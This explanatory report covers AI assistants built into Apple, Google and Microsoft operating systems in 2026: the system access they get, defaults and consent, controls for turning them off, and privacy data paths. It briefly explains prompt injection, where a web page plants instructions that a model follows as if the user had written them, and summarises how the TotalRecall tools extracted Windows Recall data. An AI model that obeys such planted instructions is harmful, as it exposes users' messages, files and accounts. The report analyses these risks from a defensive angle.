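# AI Assistants Built into Phones and Computers by Default: Consequences for Safety

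## What does it mean to build an AI assistant into the operating system?

An operating system is the software that runs a phone or computer. It controls the apps, sensors, files and settings, and every app depends on it. Until recently, people mostly used AI chatbots by opening an app or a web page and typing. During 2026, Apple and Google moved AI assistants into the operating system itself, and Microsoft began to do something similar with Windows. An assistant is system-level if the operating system gives it access or powers that ordinary apps lack.

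An assistant built into the operating system can handle requests that draw on the user's messages and email. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, its examples included finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message and pulling a hotel confirmation number from an old email. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, from May 2026, describes Gemini, the company's AI assistant, finding a class syllabus in Gmail and then putting the books in a shopping cart. A chatbot from an app store could handle such requests only if the user pasted in the message or manually connected the chatbot to the email account.

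### How a phone confines an ordinary app

A phone's operating system gives each app its own storage and stops other apps from reading or changing it. This barrier, called a sandbox, prevents a weather app from opening a chat app's history or a game from pressing "send" in a banking app. Android creates the sandbox by treating each app as a separate user, which lets it apply the older rules that kept people sharing a computer out of each other's files.

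Some of what an app may want lies outside any app's storage: the microphone, the camera, the user's location, the address book. For those the app needs a permission, a grant by the user, usually through a prompt the first time the app asks. Permissions are fairly narrow. There is one for the microphone and one for contacts, but no everyday permission for reading whatever the other apps contain and pressing their buttons. (Android's accessibility services come close, but Google built them for people who cannot use a touchscreen.)

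An assistant that works across apps needs roughly that missing permission, and there are two ways to supply it. The less intrusive way is through structured app actions. A developer declares in advance that an app offers certain tasks, such as "send a message" or "create a note", and the assistant calls the task directly. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026) presented Android's mechanism for this, AppFunctions, as an experimental preview in May. Apple similarly relies on developers to let its assistant read app data. Siri AI can draw on personal data in another company's app once the developer has connected that app to Spotlight, Apple's search index.

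The blunter way is screen automation, in which software reads an app's screen and imitates taps and typing. The app's developer doesn't have to prepare anything, so the assistant can immediately work with thousands of apps. It also means the assistant is using an interface designed for people.

Unlike a phone app, a traditional Windows program runs with the rights of whoever is signed in and can open almost any file that person can open. Microsoft (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each agent gets its own account, separate from the user's, and can ask for access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Much of the software already on the same PC has never been restricted this tightly. Building in an assistant therefore partly introduces limits on what software can access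 on Windows, whereas it loosens existing limits on phones.

### Four groups of functions

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the clearest list of what a system-level assistant needs. It explains a decision of 16 July 2026 that requires Google to open 11 Android functions to rival AI services. The Commission made the decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that makes the largest platforms open certain functions to competitors. The list has four groups, which describe Siri AI about as well as they describe Android.

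| Group | What it lets the assistant do | Functions on the Commission's list |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Start when the user calls | A long press on the home button or navigation bar; a wake word, even with the display off |
| Context | Gather data in order to understand or anticipate a need | Data that apps store on the device; proactive suggestions based on the screen and sensors; live input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers |
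| Actions | Carry out tasks in apps and in the system | Structured app actions; screen automation; system settings such as brightness or Bluetooth |
| Resources | Use enough of the hardware to do the work | AI models that come with the system; other companies' models on the device; running in the background |

Suppose someone walking home with headphones on and a locked phone in their pocket asks Gemini to order their usual from a Thai restaurant.

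The request starts with the wake word. Detecting it while the display is off, without draining the battery, requires a suitable chip and the operating system's permission to use it. An ordinary chatbot app would normally have to be open already.

The assistant next needs the user's order history to work out what "the usual" means. That history is in the delivery app's sandbox or on the delivery company's servers. If the app stores past orders on the phone and shares them, the assistant can look them up through a central index, which on Android is AppSearch. An old receipt in the user's email might also be enough. Otherwise, the assistant has to open the delivery app and read the past orders off its screen.

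If the delivery app has declared a suitable action, the assistant places the order with a single call to that action. If not, Android's screen automation, Computer Control, opens the app in a virtual window that the user does not see. The assistant looks at the window, selects the dish and fills in the delivery details, much as a person would.

All of this takes computing power while nobody is looking at the phone. Phones normally suspend apps then to save battery, so the assistant needs an exemption, which the Commission lists as background execution. It also needs a model to interpret the request and choose each step.

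In the product that Google announced in May, the user still gives the final confirmation, so they would have to take the phone out of their pocket before any money moved. Without that one tap, the product would be fully hands-free. The platform owner (the company that controls the operating system) chose to keep the tap and could remove it in a later update.

In July 2026 the Commission judged that many of the key functions were almost exclusively available to Gemini. The AI model itself is the least exclusive part. Apple gives outside developers direct access to the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, according to *What’s new in AI & machine learning*, and other companies' apps can already call Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano. A system-level assistant differs mostly in what it is allowed to do on the device. A rival app can run on the same model and still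 be unable to detect a wake word while the phone is locked or operate the delivery app.

### Preinstalled, switched on, impossible to remove

Complaints that a company has "forced" an assistant on people tend to conflate three facts. An assistant is preinstalled if it comes with the device or arrives in a system update. It is on by default if it works without the user turning it on. It is irremovable if the user cannot delete it, even if the settings let them turn it off.

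Microsoft's agents show that a feature can be installed without being on, and can be on for someone who didn't choose it. As of December 2025, the setting that permits them was present in test versions of Windows and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, but doing so turned it on for every account on the computer, including those of other people in the household. Google's Gemini comes with the phone, but its connection to Autofill, which lets it fill in forms using information from the user's other apps, stays off until the user agrees. Turning a feature off doesn't necessarily remove it, since its code and model may stay on the device.

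In the short run, whether an assistant is turned on matters most for safety, because a feature that never runs can't read or do anything. Preinstallation matters over a longer period because once the code is on a device, the platform owner can activate it with a small update, and users know this. In November 2026 Microsoft planned to offer Copilot, its AI assistant, as an optional extra in the Windows 11 search box, and TechRadar's *'Opt-in always becomes opt-out later'* took its title from users' sceptical response. The annoyed users' prediction doesn't prove anything about Microsoft's plans, but it describes a change that the platform owner has the power to make.

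### On the device or in the cloud

An on-device model runs on the phone or computer and sends no data to a server. A cloud model runs in a data centre, so the device has to send it the request and any personal material that goes with it. Current assistants use both. Shi describes a tool for Android developers with four settings: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, use only the device, or use only the cloud.

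Apple's models show why companies split the work between devices and servers. Apple built its current generation of five models in collaboration with Google. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The larger has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts that suit a given request, using 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. The other three run on servers under Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple says never stores user data or shows it to anyone, including Apple. The strongest model, which handles complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

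So by Apple's own description, the requests that involve the most independent action are the most likely to leave the device. The search index can stay on the phone, as Apple stresses it does, while the email that answers the question goes to a server as part of the request.

Running a model locally keeps data away from a server's operator, but a small model on the phone can still misread a request or follow a malicious instruction. If it can send messages, data can leave the phone that way.

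### What the three companies ship in late 2026

**Apple.** In mid-September Apple (2026) released version 27 of its operating systems and began rolling out Siri AI as a beta in English, with five more languages due in October. Its models stem from an agreement that Google (2026) and Apple announced in January, under which Apple bases its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices on 2 November 2026, its chief executive John Ternus confirmed in an earnings call (AppleInsider, *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience*, 2026).

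That number is an upper limit for Siri AI, and the actual figure is probably far lower. *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) notes that the new assistant needs recent hardware. Among iPhones that means the 15 Pro models and everything from the iPhone 16 on, while iOS 27 itself installs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, according to Engadget's *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*. Apple also said in June that Siri AI would be missing at first from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU and from all its devices in China. The similar figure of more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, reported in AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026), measures how much people use Siri and gives little indication of how many have the new version.

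Gemini Intelligence is Google's name for the Gemini functions built more deeply into Android. Google started testing app automation early in 2026 with DoorDash for deliveries and Uber for rides, and Ars Technica's *Android is getting a big AI overhaul in 2026* (2026) called it very frustrating at launch. By 10 November, Google had announced an expansion to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27 (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026). On the Pixel 10 series, the automations now cover grocery orders, rides and restaurant reservations (Keverenge, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*, 2026). Google is also extending task automation to Japan, the United Kingdom and India, according to HelenTech's *Google、Gemini Intelligence のタスク自動化を日本にも展開へ* (2026).

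Android's assistant features run on Google's Gemini models, including the small Gemini Nano on the device. The next version, Nano 4, was due on flagship phones before the end of 2026. Android's potential reach is larger than Apple's. Google counted three billion active Android devices in May 2021, and the Commission estimates that around 60% of European mobile users are on Android. But Google reserves Gemini Intelligence for what it describes as its most advanced devices, so the number that can run it today must be far smaller.

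**Microsoft.** Windows is the least settled of the three. At the end of 2025, Copilot Actions, the feature that clicks and types in other programs, was an experiment for people who test unfinished versions of Windows. In September 2026, Microsoft presented a new Copilot app that combines chat, coding and the Office programs with Autopilot, an always-on agent billed by usage (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*). Autopilot was not due to enter private preview until the end of that month (Millward, 2026, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*). ComputerBase's *Windows 11*, a German report from October, describes a new search function that will serve as the starting point for agents and a push to run more AI requests on the PC itself.

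Copilot first ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has since added others, including Anthropic's and its own. Microsoft counted more than 1.4 billion monthly active Windows devices in mid-2025. The number using agents that can act across the system in late 2026 is likely to be a tiny fraction of that.

### Which risks are new?

Any chatbot app carries several risks, even if it is not built into the operating system. It can give wrong answers confidently, and its operator may keep the conversations. If it reads a web page, the page can contain instructions that the model follows as though the user had written them, an attack known as prompt injection.

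In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, from June 2026, Apple objects that EU rules would let rival assistants read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app. It adds that researchers have already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos, or to permanently alter files and account settings. Apple had good reason to make its competitors' access sound dangerous. But the danger it describes comes from the access, whichever company's assistant has it, and Siri AI needs much of the same access to do what Apple advertises.

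Prompt injection is a good test case because it affects both ordinary chatbot apps and system-level assistants. In a chatbot app, a hijacked model can mislead its user and perhaps leak the conversation, while in a system-level assistant the same attack might reach the user's messages, files and accounts. Other possible new risks have less to do with attackers. An assistant can take in data that nobody gave it, it can reach people who never chose it, and one faulty update can change its behaviour on a very large number of devices. Comparing each case with the same model in an ordinary app helps separate the risks that already existed there from those that arise only because the assistant is part of the operating system.

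## Do users choose the assistant, and can they turn it off?

Most people leave most settings alone. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants, on matters such as organ donation and green electricity. The studies compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who had to pick it themselves. The pooled difference between the two groups (d) was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

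Suppose that people's inclination towards an option follows a bell curve, and that making the option the default shifts the whole curve by 0.68 standard deviations. If 50% of people would choose the option for themselves, about 75% end up with it when it is the default, and if 20% would choose it, about 44% do.

The effect of defaults varied a lot between studies, and in two of them the default backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer matters than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the normal state of affairs. An assistant that comes with the phone fits both descriptions fairly well.

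The true effect is probably smaller than 0.68, because researchers publish striking results more readily than null ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this across many kinds of nudge (small changes in how a choice is presented), and the average effect fell to d = 0.04. That average mixes defaults with weaker measures such as reminders and labels, so it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

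*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent field experiment, closer to the case of phones and computers, on people who used Google in a desktop browser. Asking them to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so most of them apparently did want Google. But when the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back, which the paper attributes to lasting inattention. People can therefore keep a default even when they prefer something else.

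There is much less public evidence about AI features. The platform owners can see how many people turn an assistant off, but the figures they publicise are for devices and requests. Outsiders mostly have complaints to go on. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs*, describes a "vocal minority" of readers who reject all AI tools, but we can't tell from this how many quieter people agree with them.

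### Why leaving it on is weak evidence of consent

Suppose an assistant is on by default for 100 people, and 60 of them would rather not have it. If a quarter of those 60 find the switch and turn it off, 85 people still have the assistant on, including 45 who don't want it. These numbers are invented, but a company in this position could truthfully report that 85% of users had kept the feature.

Usage figures have a similar problem if the assistant takes over something people already did. When iOS 27 came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained that Siri AI, once enabled, shares one interface with Spotlight (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*). Someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or a contact now also invokes Siri, even if they have no interest in an assistant.

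Under EU law, inaction doesn't count as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in its October 2019 Planet49 judgment, about a lottery website that had pre-ticked the box allowing advertising cookies. The court reasoned that a visitor who leaves a ticked box alone may not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box. The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

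Still, not every AI feature in the EU must be opt-in, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also argue that it needs the data to provide a service the user signed up for, or that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's interests. The second argument succeeded in May 2025, when a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, even though users could only opt out. Using private messages would be harder to justify, particularly if they reveal something about health or religion, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for such data.

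A second privacy law, the ePrivacy Directive, covers access to information stored on a person's device. It requires consent unless the access is strictly necessary for a service that the user explicitly asked for. An assistant that looks up a hotel booking in a user's email because they just asked about the hotel probably qualifies for this exception. Reading the same email in the background to prepare suggestions the user didn't request is less likely to qualify. It is also unclear how far the rule applies if a model on the device reads the data but doesn't send it anywhere.

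The DMA also requires gatekeepers to let users easily uninstall apps from their operating systems, except for apps that are essential to the system or device and that other companies couldn't technically offer separately. This exception gives a platform owner a reason to integrate its assistant more tightly into the system, because that makes it easier to argue that the assistant is essential.

The uninstall rule has had little practical effect on Siri AI so far, because EU users have the assistant only on devices the rule doesn't cover. At launch, Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU but offered it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset (Apple, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, the Commission applied the DMA to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's.

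### Apple removes the master switch

Apple Intelligence was opt-in at first. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*, a help page from that period, describes a single switch in Settings that downloaded the AI models when turned on and deleted them when turned off. In January 2025, with iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3, Apple began enabling the features automatically during setup but kept the switch.

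Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* compared settings screens and found that the switch for turning off Apple Intelligence, present in iOS 26, was missing from the first iOS 27 test version in June 2026. The finished systems came out in September without it. On Macs, the upgrade also downloads a multi-gigabyte model the next time the computer is online, and the owner can't prevent it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026).

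The upgrade reversed choices that people had already made. Dormann (2026), a security researcher, wrote on 15 September that features which depend on Apple Intelligence came back on in iOS 27 for users who had disabled it. Tsai (2026), in *I Said No and Apple Said Yes*, a post on an Apple software blog, quotes the web developer David Bushell, who had turned off "Apple Intelligence & Siri" on a Mac and found the features enabled after moving to macOS 27. Two accounts aren't enough to establish how common this was, but they agree and concern different operating systems.

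The remaining controls are smaller and spread across different places. According to Apple's help page for macOS 27, the controls for Siri AI and notification summaries are in System Settings, those for message summaries are in Messages, and those for email summaries and suggested replies are in Mail. Voicemail suggestions are controlled in the Phone app, and writing prompts in Journal. Some controls are in places that are hard to guess. To block the writing features on an iPhone, Dormann had to open Screen Time, which many people know as a way to limit their children's phone use. There the user turns on "Content & Privacy Restrictions", opens the Siri page and disallows "Writing Assistance".

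That page also offers a choice between Siri AI and the older Siri Classic. When Dormann picked Classic, none of the AI settings below the menu changed, so it was unclear which combination contained less AI. The menu probably controls which version of Siri the phone allows, separately from the features below it.

#### What stays when Siri is off

Siri AI is only one part of Apple Intelligence, so turning it off leaves other features in place. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* directs people who don't use Siri AI to Writing Tools, which rewrite and summarise text, and to Visual Intelligence, which identifies what the camera sees. AppleInsider's *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27* explains that switching the features off doesn't delete their models, and the owner has to remove the model folder by hand.

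Bushell also found several Siri processes still running on the Mac after turning Siri off, and couldn't stop them. Bushell didn't claim to know what they were for, and they may have been doing something quite ordinary. Turning Siri off therefore doesn't stop all of its code, but this doesn't show that an AI model was reading anything.

Apple Intelligence has no single setting that turns off the cloud features and keeps the local ones. In June 2026, someone asked about this in the Apple developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, on behalf of organisations that would accept AI only if it stayed on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple doesn't provide such a setting, though administrators can turn off individual features that may use the cloud. EFF wants Apple to add one for all users and points to Samsung, which offered an on-device-only option for its Galaxy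 AI features.

#### A misread log and a fair comparison

Bushell's most alarming claim, that macOS had been "phoning home every 15 minutes with personal data", was wrong. It referred to a setting called Apple Intelligence Report, which can be set to off, 15 minutes or 7 days. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that the report is a log where users can see what Apple Intelligence has already sent to Apple's servers, and that the chosen period doesn't cause any extra data to leave the Mac. Tsai accepted the correction and added that Apple's wording had been confusing. The rest of the complaint holds up. Apple had switched on something Bushell had refused and removed the control for refusing it again.

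Anyone who turned off the report to protect their privacy blocked nothing and lost a record of their own data.

John Gruber, a longtime commentator on Apple, doubted that a master switch makes sense. In *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, Tsai (2026) quotes his view that asking for one is like asking for a switch to turn off Spotlight. The comparison has some merit, because "Apple Intelligence" is a brand name for features as different as photo editing and call summaries, and they may end up as unremarkable as search. Tsai answered that Mac users can turn off both Spotlight's index and its search window, and that this is a good thing. Apple also shipped a master switch until 2026, so one must be technically possible.

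MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) describes RemoveMacAI, an unofficial open-source program that disables the features, deletes the models and stops them from coming back. According to its developer, quoted by Tsai, it installs a configuration profile, the kind of file employers use to manage company Macs, and deletes the models through Apple's own service for such files. It blocks new downloads by redirecting the requests to a closed port on the same computer. The system's built-in tamper protection stays on, and the user can undo everything.

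macOS already contains many of the restrictions that a master switch would need, but Apple leaves them out of the ordinary settings. Some settings had no official restriction, so the tool has to force them. Lovejoy's outlet, 9to5Mac, warned that using the tool could be risky, and a future macOS update might well break it. Lovejoy reports a suggestion that Apple may have to offer removal itself to protect Mac sales.

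#### Excluding single apps

Apple has since given users more control over what Siri AI can read. Its release notes of 26 October 2026 list an Excluded Apps setting in iOS 27.2, which lets users choose apps that Siri, Search and suggestions can't access. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the setting in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* because EFF had campaigned for something very similar, a simple way to keep the system's AI out of an app even if some features stop working. EFF worries most about encrypted messaging apps, whose messages might otherwise leave the phone for processing in the cloud without the user knowing.

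When Siri AI launched in September, a user who wanted to keep it out of an app had to change several settings for that app. Even then, Siri could still read the app whenever it was on the screen, and neither the user nor the app's developer could prevent it. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) explains that the new setting blocks this access. If the user excludes the messaging app Signal, Siri can't pick out information even from an open Signal chat. If they exclude Messages, they can no longer ask Siri to read or answer their texts. EFF takes this loss of convenience as a sign that the block is real.

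Excluded Apps is a list of exceptions, so access is still the default. A newly installed app isn't on the list until the user remembers to add it.

### Android: turning off the history doesn't turn off the access

Google gives Gemini separate settings for what it can reach and for what Google keeps afterwards. Many people confused the two in the summer of 2025, and Google's own email to users was partly to blame. The email announced that from 7 July Gemini would be able to help with Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities on Android phones "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". Gemini Apps Activity is the setting that saves a user's conversations with Gemini. (Google later renamed it Keep Activity.)

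Some recipients had turned that setting off because they wanted less to do with Gemini, and the email read as if Google were about to override that choice. Google replied that the change was good for privacy. Until then, people had to let Google save their conversations if they wanted Gemini to place calls or send texts, and now they could refuse and still use the feature. Google also said that Gemini would not normally read or summarise WhatsApp messages through this connection.

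The change removed an unreasonable condition for people who wanted Gemini to send texts, but it also opened a connection that others hadn't asked for, including people who thought they had already turned off Gemini's app access. They could turn the connection off in a separate menu for connected apps, though Ars Technica complained at the time that the email didn't clearly explain how.

By default, Google keeps conversations, may show them to human reviewers and uses them to train its products. When a user turns the activity setting off, Google still stores each interaction for 72 hours, according to EFF. Google states in its documentation that it doesn't review these stored conversations or use them to improve its AI. EFF objects that this seems to be an internal policy, with no technical barrier to stop Google from looking at them.

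As of November 2026, users can limit what Gemini can reach by opening the Gemini app's settings and selecting "Personal Intelligence", then "Connected Apps". They choose which apps go on this list. EFF likes that the list is opt-in but finds the process less intuitive than it should be and less direct than Apple's new setting. Signal doesn't appear on the list because it doesn't support the connection.

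Two other settings bypass the list, however. Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications, which can include the text of a Signal message. "Use screen and app data" lets Gemini read whatever app is open. Users can turn off either setting but can't make an exception for one app. Device Assistance is also needed for basic tasks such as setting a timer by voice, so a user who turns it off to keep Gemini from reading notifications loses voice timers too. For that reason, EFF thinks most people already have it on.

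Switching back to the older Google Assistant is at best a temporary way to avoid Gemini. In March 2025, Google announced that Gemini would replace Assistant on most phones, and in December it extended the changeover into 2026. Apple could also withdraw Siri Classic, which EFF describes as available "for now".

### Windows: easy to uninstall, harder to keep away

Copilot is the simplest of the three to remove. Since 2024 it has been an ordinary app on Windows 11, and users can uninstall it from the list of installed apps. Uninstalling the app doesn't remove the separate Copilot buttons in Microsoft's Edge browser and the Office programs. As of 2025, users had to clear a box called "Enable Copilot" in Word, Excel and PowerPoint individually, on each computer they used.

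Copilot may also return after a user turns it off. In April 2025 The Register reported a complaint that Copilot had re-enabled itself after a user blocked it with a Windows policy setting. Another user attributed this to Microsoft rebuilding Copilot as a separate app, which the old policy didn't cover. A product change like this can undo a user's choice even if nobody at Microsoft decided to ignore it.

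Updates can also remove an assistant. In March 2025 a Windows update accidentally uninstalled Copilot from some computers and unpinned it from the taskbar. Microsoft acknowledged the bug and told people how to reinstall the app.

In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it would automatically install another app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on Windows computers that already had the Office programs. Administrators of business accounts could opt out beforehand, but people at home could only delete the app after it was installed. Microsoft exempted the European Economic Area, which suggests it can ship Windows without the app where it sees a reason to.

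Microsoft has occasionally moved towards asking users before turning on AI features. In June 2024, after strong criticism from security researchers, it made Recall, which regularly saves pictures of the screen, opt-in before releasing it. Its November 2026 plan for Copilot in the Windows search box was also opt-in.

### Two lawsuits over bundled AI

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft on 27 October 2025. A year earlier, Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions in Australia and raised the price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to the commission, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers found out about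 it only if they started to cancel.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025, saying it could have been clearer, and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. The regulator had asked the Federal Court for penalties and compensation, and the court had not ruled by the end of that year.

The case is about prices and disclosure under consumer law, so a win for the regulator wouldn't establish a general right to software without AI. But if hiding the version without AI behind the cancel button misleads customers, another platform owner that promotes an AI feature while making the off switch hard to find might have a similar problem, at least where money is involved.

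The American case, *Thele v. Google*, is about privacy. In a complaint filed in a federal court in California on 11 November 2025, a Google user alleges that the company turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet in October 2025 without asking. According to the complaint, users previously had to enable Gemini themselves, but after the change they had to search through privacy settings to disable it. The suit relies on a 1967 California law that forbids recording confidential communications without everyone's consent.

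Google has disputed much of the factual basis for the allegations. When similar claims spread online that November, it said that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that Gmail's "smart features" had existed for years, and that it didn't train Gemini on the contents of people's emails. These features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. American users had to turn them off themselves, whether Google had changed the setting or had always had it on. No court had ruled on the allegations by the end of 2025.

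The suit is about Google's online services, which people also use on iPhones and PCs, not about Android itself. But Gemini on Android draws on the same Gmail account, so a user who checks every setting on the phone can still miss one that belongs to the account.

### A test of meaningful refusal

Leaving the assistant on should count as a choice only if users can find the control that turns it off, the control covers everything they would expect, and it still works after the next update.

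| Assistant | Can the user find it? | Does it cover everything? | Does it survive an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, with Siri AI | Partly: the Siri settings are easy to find, the rest are spread over many apps | No: other AI features and the models remain | Two users reported that version 27 turned features back on |
| Gemini on Android | Partly: the settings are several menus deep | No: the screen and notification settings can expose apps that are not on the list | In July 2025 Google changed what an existing "off" meant |
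| Copilot on Windows | Yes, for the app itself | No: Edge and Office have their own controls | A user reported in 2025 that it returned after being blocked |

None of the three passes, and updates are probably the most serious weakness. A user can learn a confusing menu once but can't easily recheck every setting after every update, and most users have no reason to suspect that they should.

Some reversals are accidental. In February 2022, Apple acknowledged that a bug in iOS 15 had turned on sharing of Siri recordings on a small portion of devices. The upgrade to version 27 is harder to excuse because Apple removed the control people had used to refuse.

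An update can also give the assistant access to more data without changing the user's settings. The update that introduced Excluded Apps also let Siri AI draw on voicemails, Safari history, the people invited to calendar events and photos attached to messages. By November, Siri AI could draw on more kinds of data than when a user had chosen their settings in September. To pass the third condition, a platform owner would have to leave new kinds of access off for people who had already refused the old ones, or at least ask them again.

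In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), EFF says people should "always" be able to keep their data out of AI training, but it puts less weight on being able to get rid of AI features altogether, which would "really be nice". That ranking seems right for a chatbot in a browser tab, since anyone can close the tab. It fits a system-level assistant less well, because the assistant can read messages and press buttons even if the company never trains on the user's data.

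Users who can't turn the assistant off can avoid upgrading their operating system or switch to a different one. Several of Tsai's readers planned to stay on an older version of macOS, which works until Apple stops issuing security fixes for it. EFF's *How to Opt Out of the Major Operating Systems* (2026) recommends Linux to "those who dare to try it". Switching is realistic for some computer owners, but it helps much less if someone's bank, employer and family all expect to reach them through an iPhone or an Android phone.

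## What private data does the assistant see, and where does that data go?

Suppose someone asks their phone, "When is Mum's operation?" The answer is in a message their mother sent in an end-to-end encrypted chat. End-to-end encryption lets only the participants' devices read the messages, so the company that runs the chat service can't. The assistant has to find the message after the phone has decrypted it, and the search can leave extra copies of its text behind.

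### From a message to an answer

To reach the assistant, a message must leave the messaging app's sandbox. The app may share it with the system's search index, or the assistant may read it in a notification. The assistant can also read it off the screen while the chat is open. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that Google calls this "Intelligent Screen Context" and Apple calls it "Onscreen Awareness" or "Visual Intelligence". Reading the screen is the least selective route because the assistant takes in whatever is visible.

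The assistant may also see outgoing messages. If the user asks it to polish a reply, it reads the draft before the chat app encrypts it. EFF warned in an article excerpted in Briefly's *When AI and Secure Chat Meet, Users Deserve Strong Controls* that companies can usually see text composed with such tools and receive at least a temporary copy.

If the app shares the message, the system adds it to an index on the device. Such an index often holds both the text and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text means. With embeddings, a search for "operation" can find a message that only mentions "surgery". Embeddings are unreadable to a person but can reveal what the original text said. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) therefore treats embeddings, summaries and inferred facts as private data in their own right. If the mother later deletes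 the message, the system also has to delete everything derived from it.

The system then selects what the model reads. It could pass on only the message with the date, or a month of the chat along with the user's calendar and some emails from the hospital. The user rarely sees this step. Yet it largely determines how much privacy the user loses, because the model can't misuse or leak data it never received. A broad selection also lets the model infer things nobody wrote down. For example, a hospital appointment and a pharmacy receipt may together reveal a diagnosis.

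Whether the model runs on the phone or on a server matters only once it processes the data. Afterwards, some of that data may remain in the conversation history, in error reports or in a training set. With Gemini's default settings, for example, an answer that quotes a message from the user's mother becomes part of a saved conversation that Google may use for training, even if she has never used Gemini.

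### Windows Recall, before and after the redesign

Microsoft's Recall, announced in May 2024 for a new line of Windows PCs, is the best-documented case because it keeps its data on the user's own computer, where researchers can examine it. Working entirely on the PC, Recall saved a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and put it in a searchable database, so that users could find a half-remembered web page by describing it.

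Researchers who tried an early version of Recall found that it didn't encrypt the data it stored. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, wrote a program named TotalRecall that made the data trivial to copy, according to the Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. Malicious software on the PC could collect the whole history without an attacker having to break into any Microsoft server. That history could include a briefly visible password or a chat message that had since disappeared from the chat app. Without Recall, the same software would mostly have found saved files and whatever the user did after the infection.

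Microsoft delayed the release by almost a year and rebuilt the feature. The new version is off by default. It encrypts everything it stores and processes the data in an enclave, a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. Before it shows anything, it requires Windows Hello, which checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN. It is also designed to leave out sensitive information such as financial details.

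The redesign fixed the worst problem, but tests of the released version found others. In August 2025, The Register reported that the filter for sensitive information still missed some card numbers and passwords. In April 2026, Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded. In PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, Hagenah sums up the problem it found as "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." TotalRecall Reloaded does not break the enclave itself, but once the user has signed in to Recall, the enclave decrypts the data and passes it to an ordinary process for display, where other software running under the same user account can read it.

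The attack needs no administrator rights and doesn't break the encryption, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, confirmed the finding. Microsoft reviewed the report and closed it, saying the behaviour was consistent with the protections it intended.

Microsoft has a point, because malicious software running in a Windows user's account can already read their documents and record what they type. But few other files on a PC contain so much about its owner's life, and Microsoft had advertised the enclave as secure. Recall's encryption probably works well against someone who steals the laptop or has another account on the same PC. It protects much less against malicious software running in the owner's account, which is how TotalRecall originally worked.

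Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses its snapshots on the PC without using the cloud, but other data connected with Recall may still leave the PC. Chung and Badhe list several related functions that have their own data paths, including requests for information about web pages, screenshots that users attach to feedback, diagnostics and Copilot.

### What Private Cloud Compute promises

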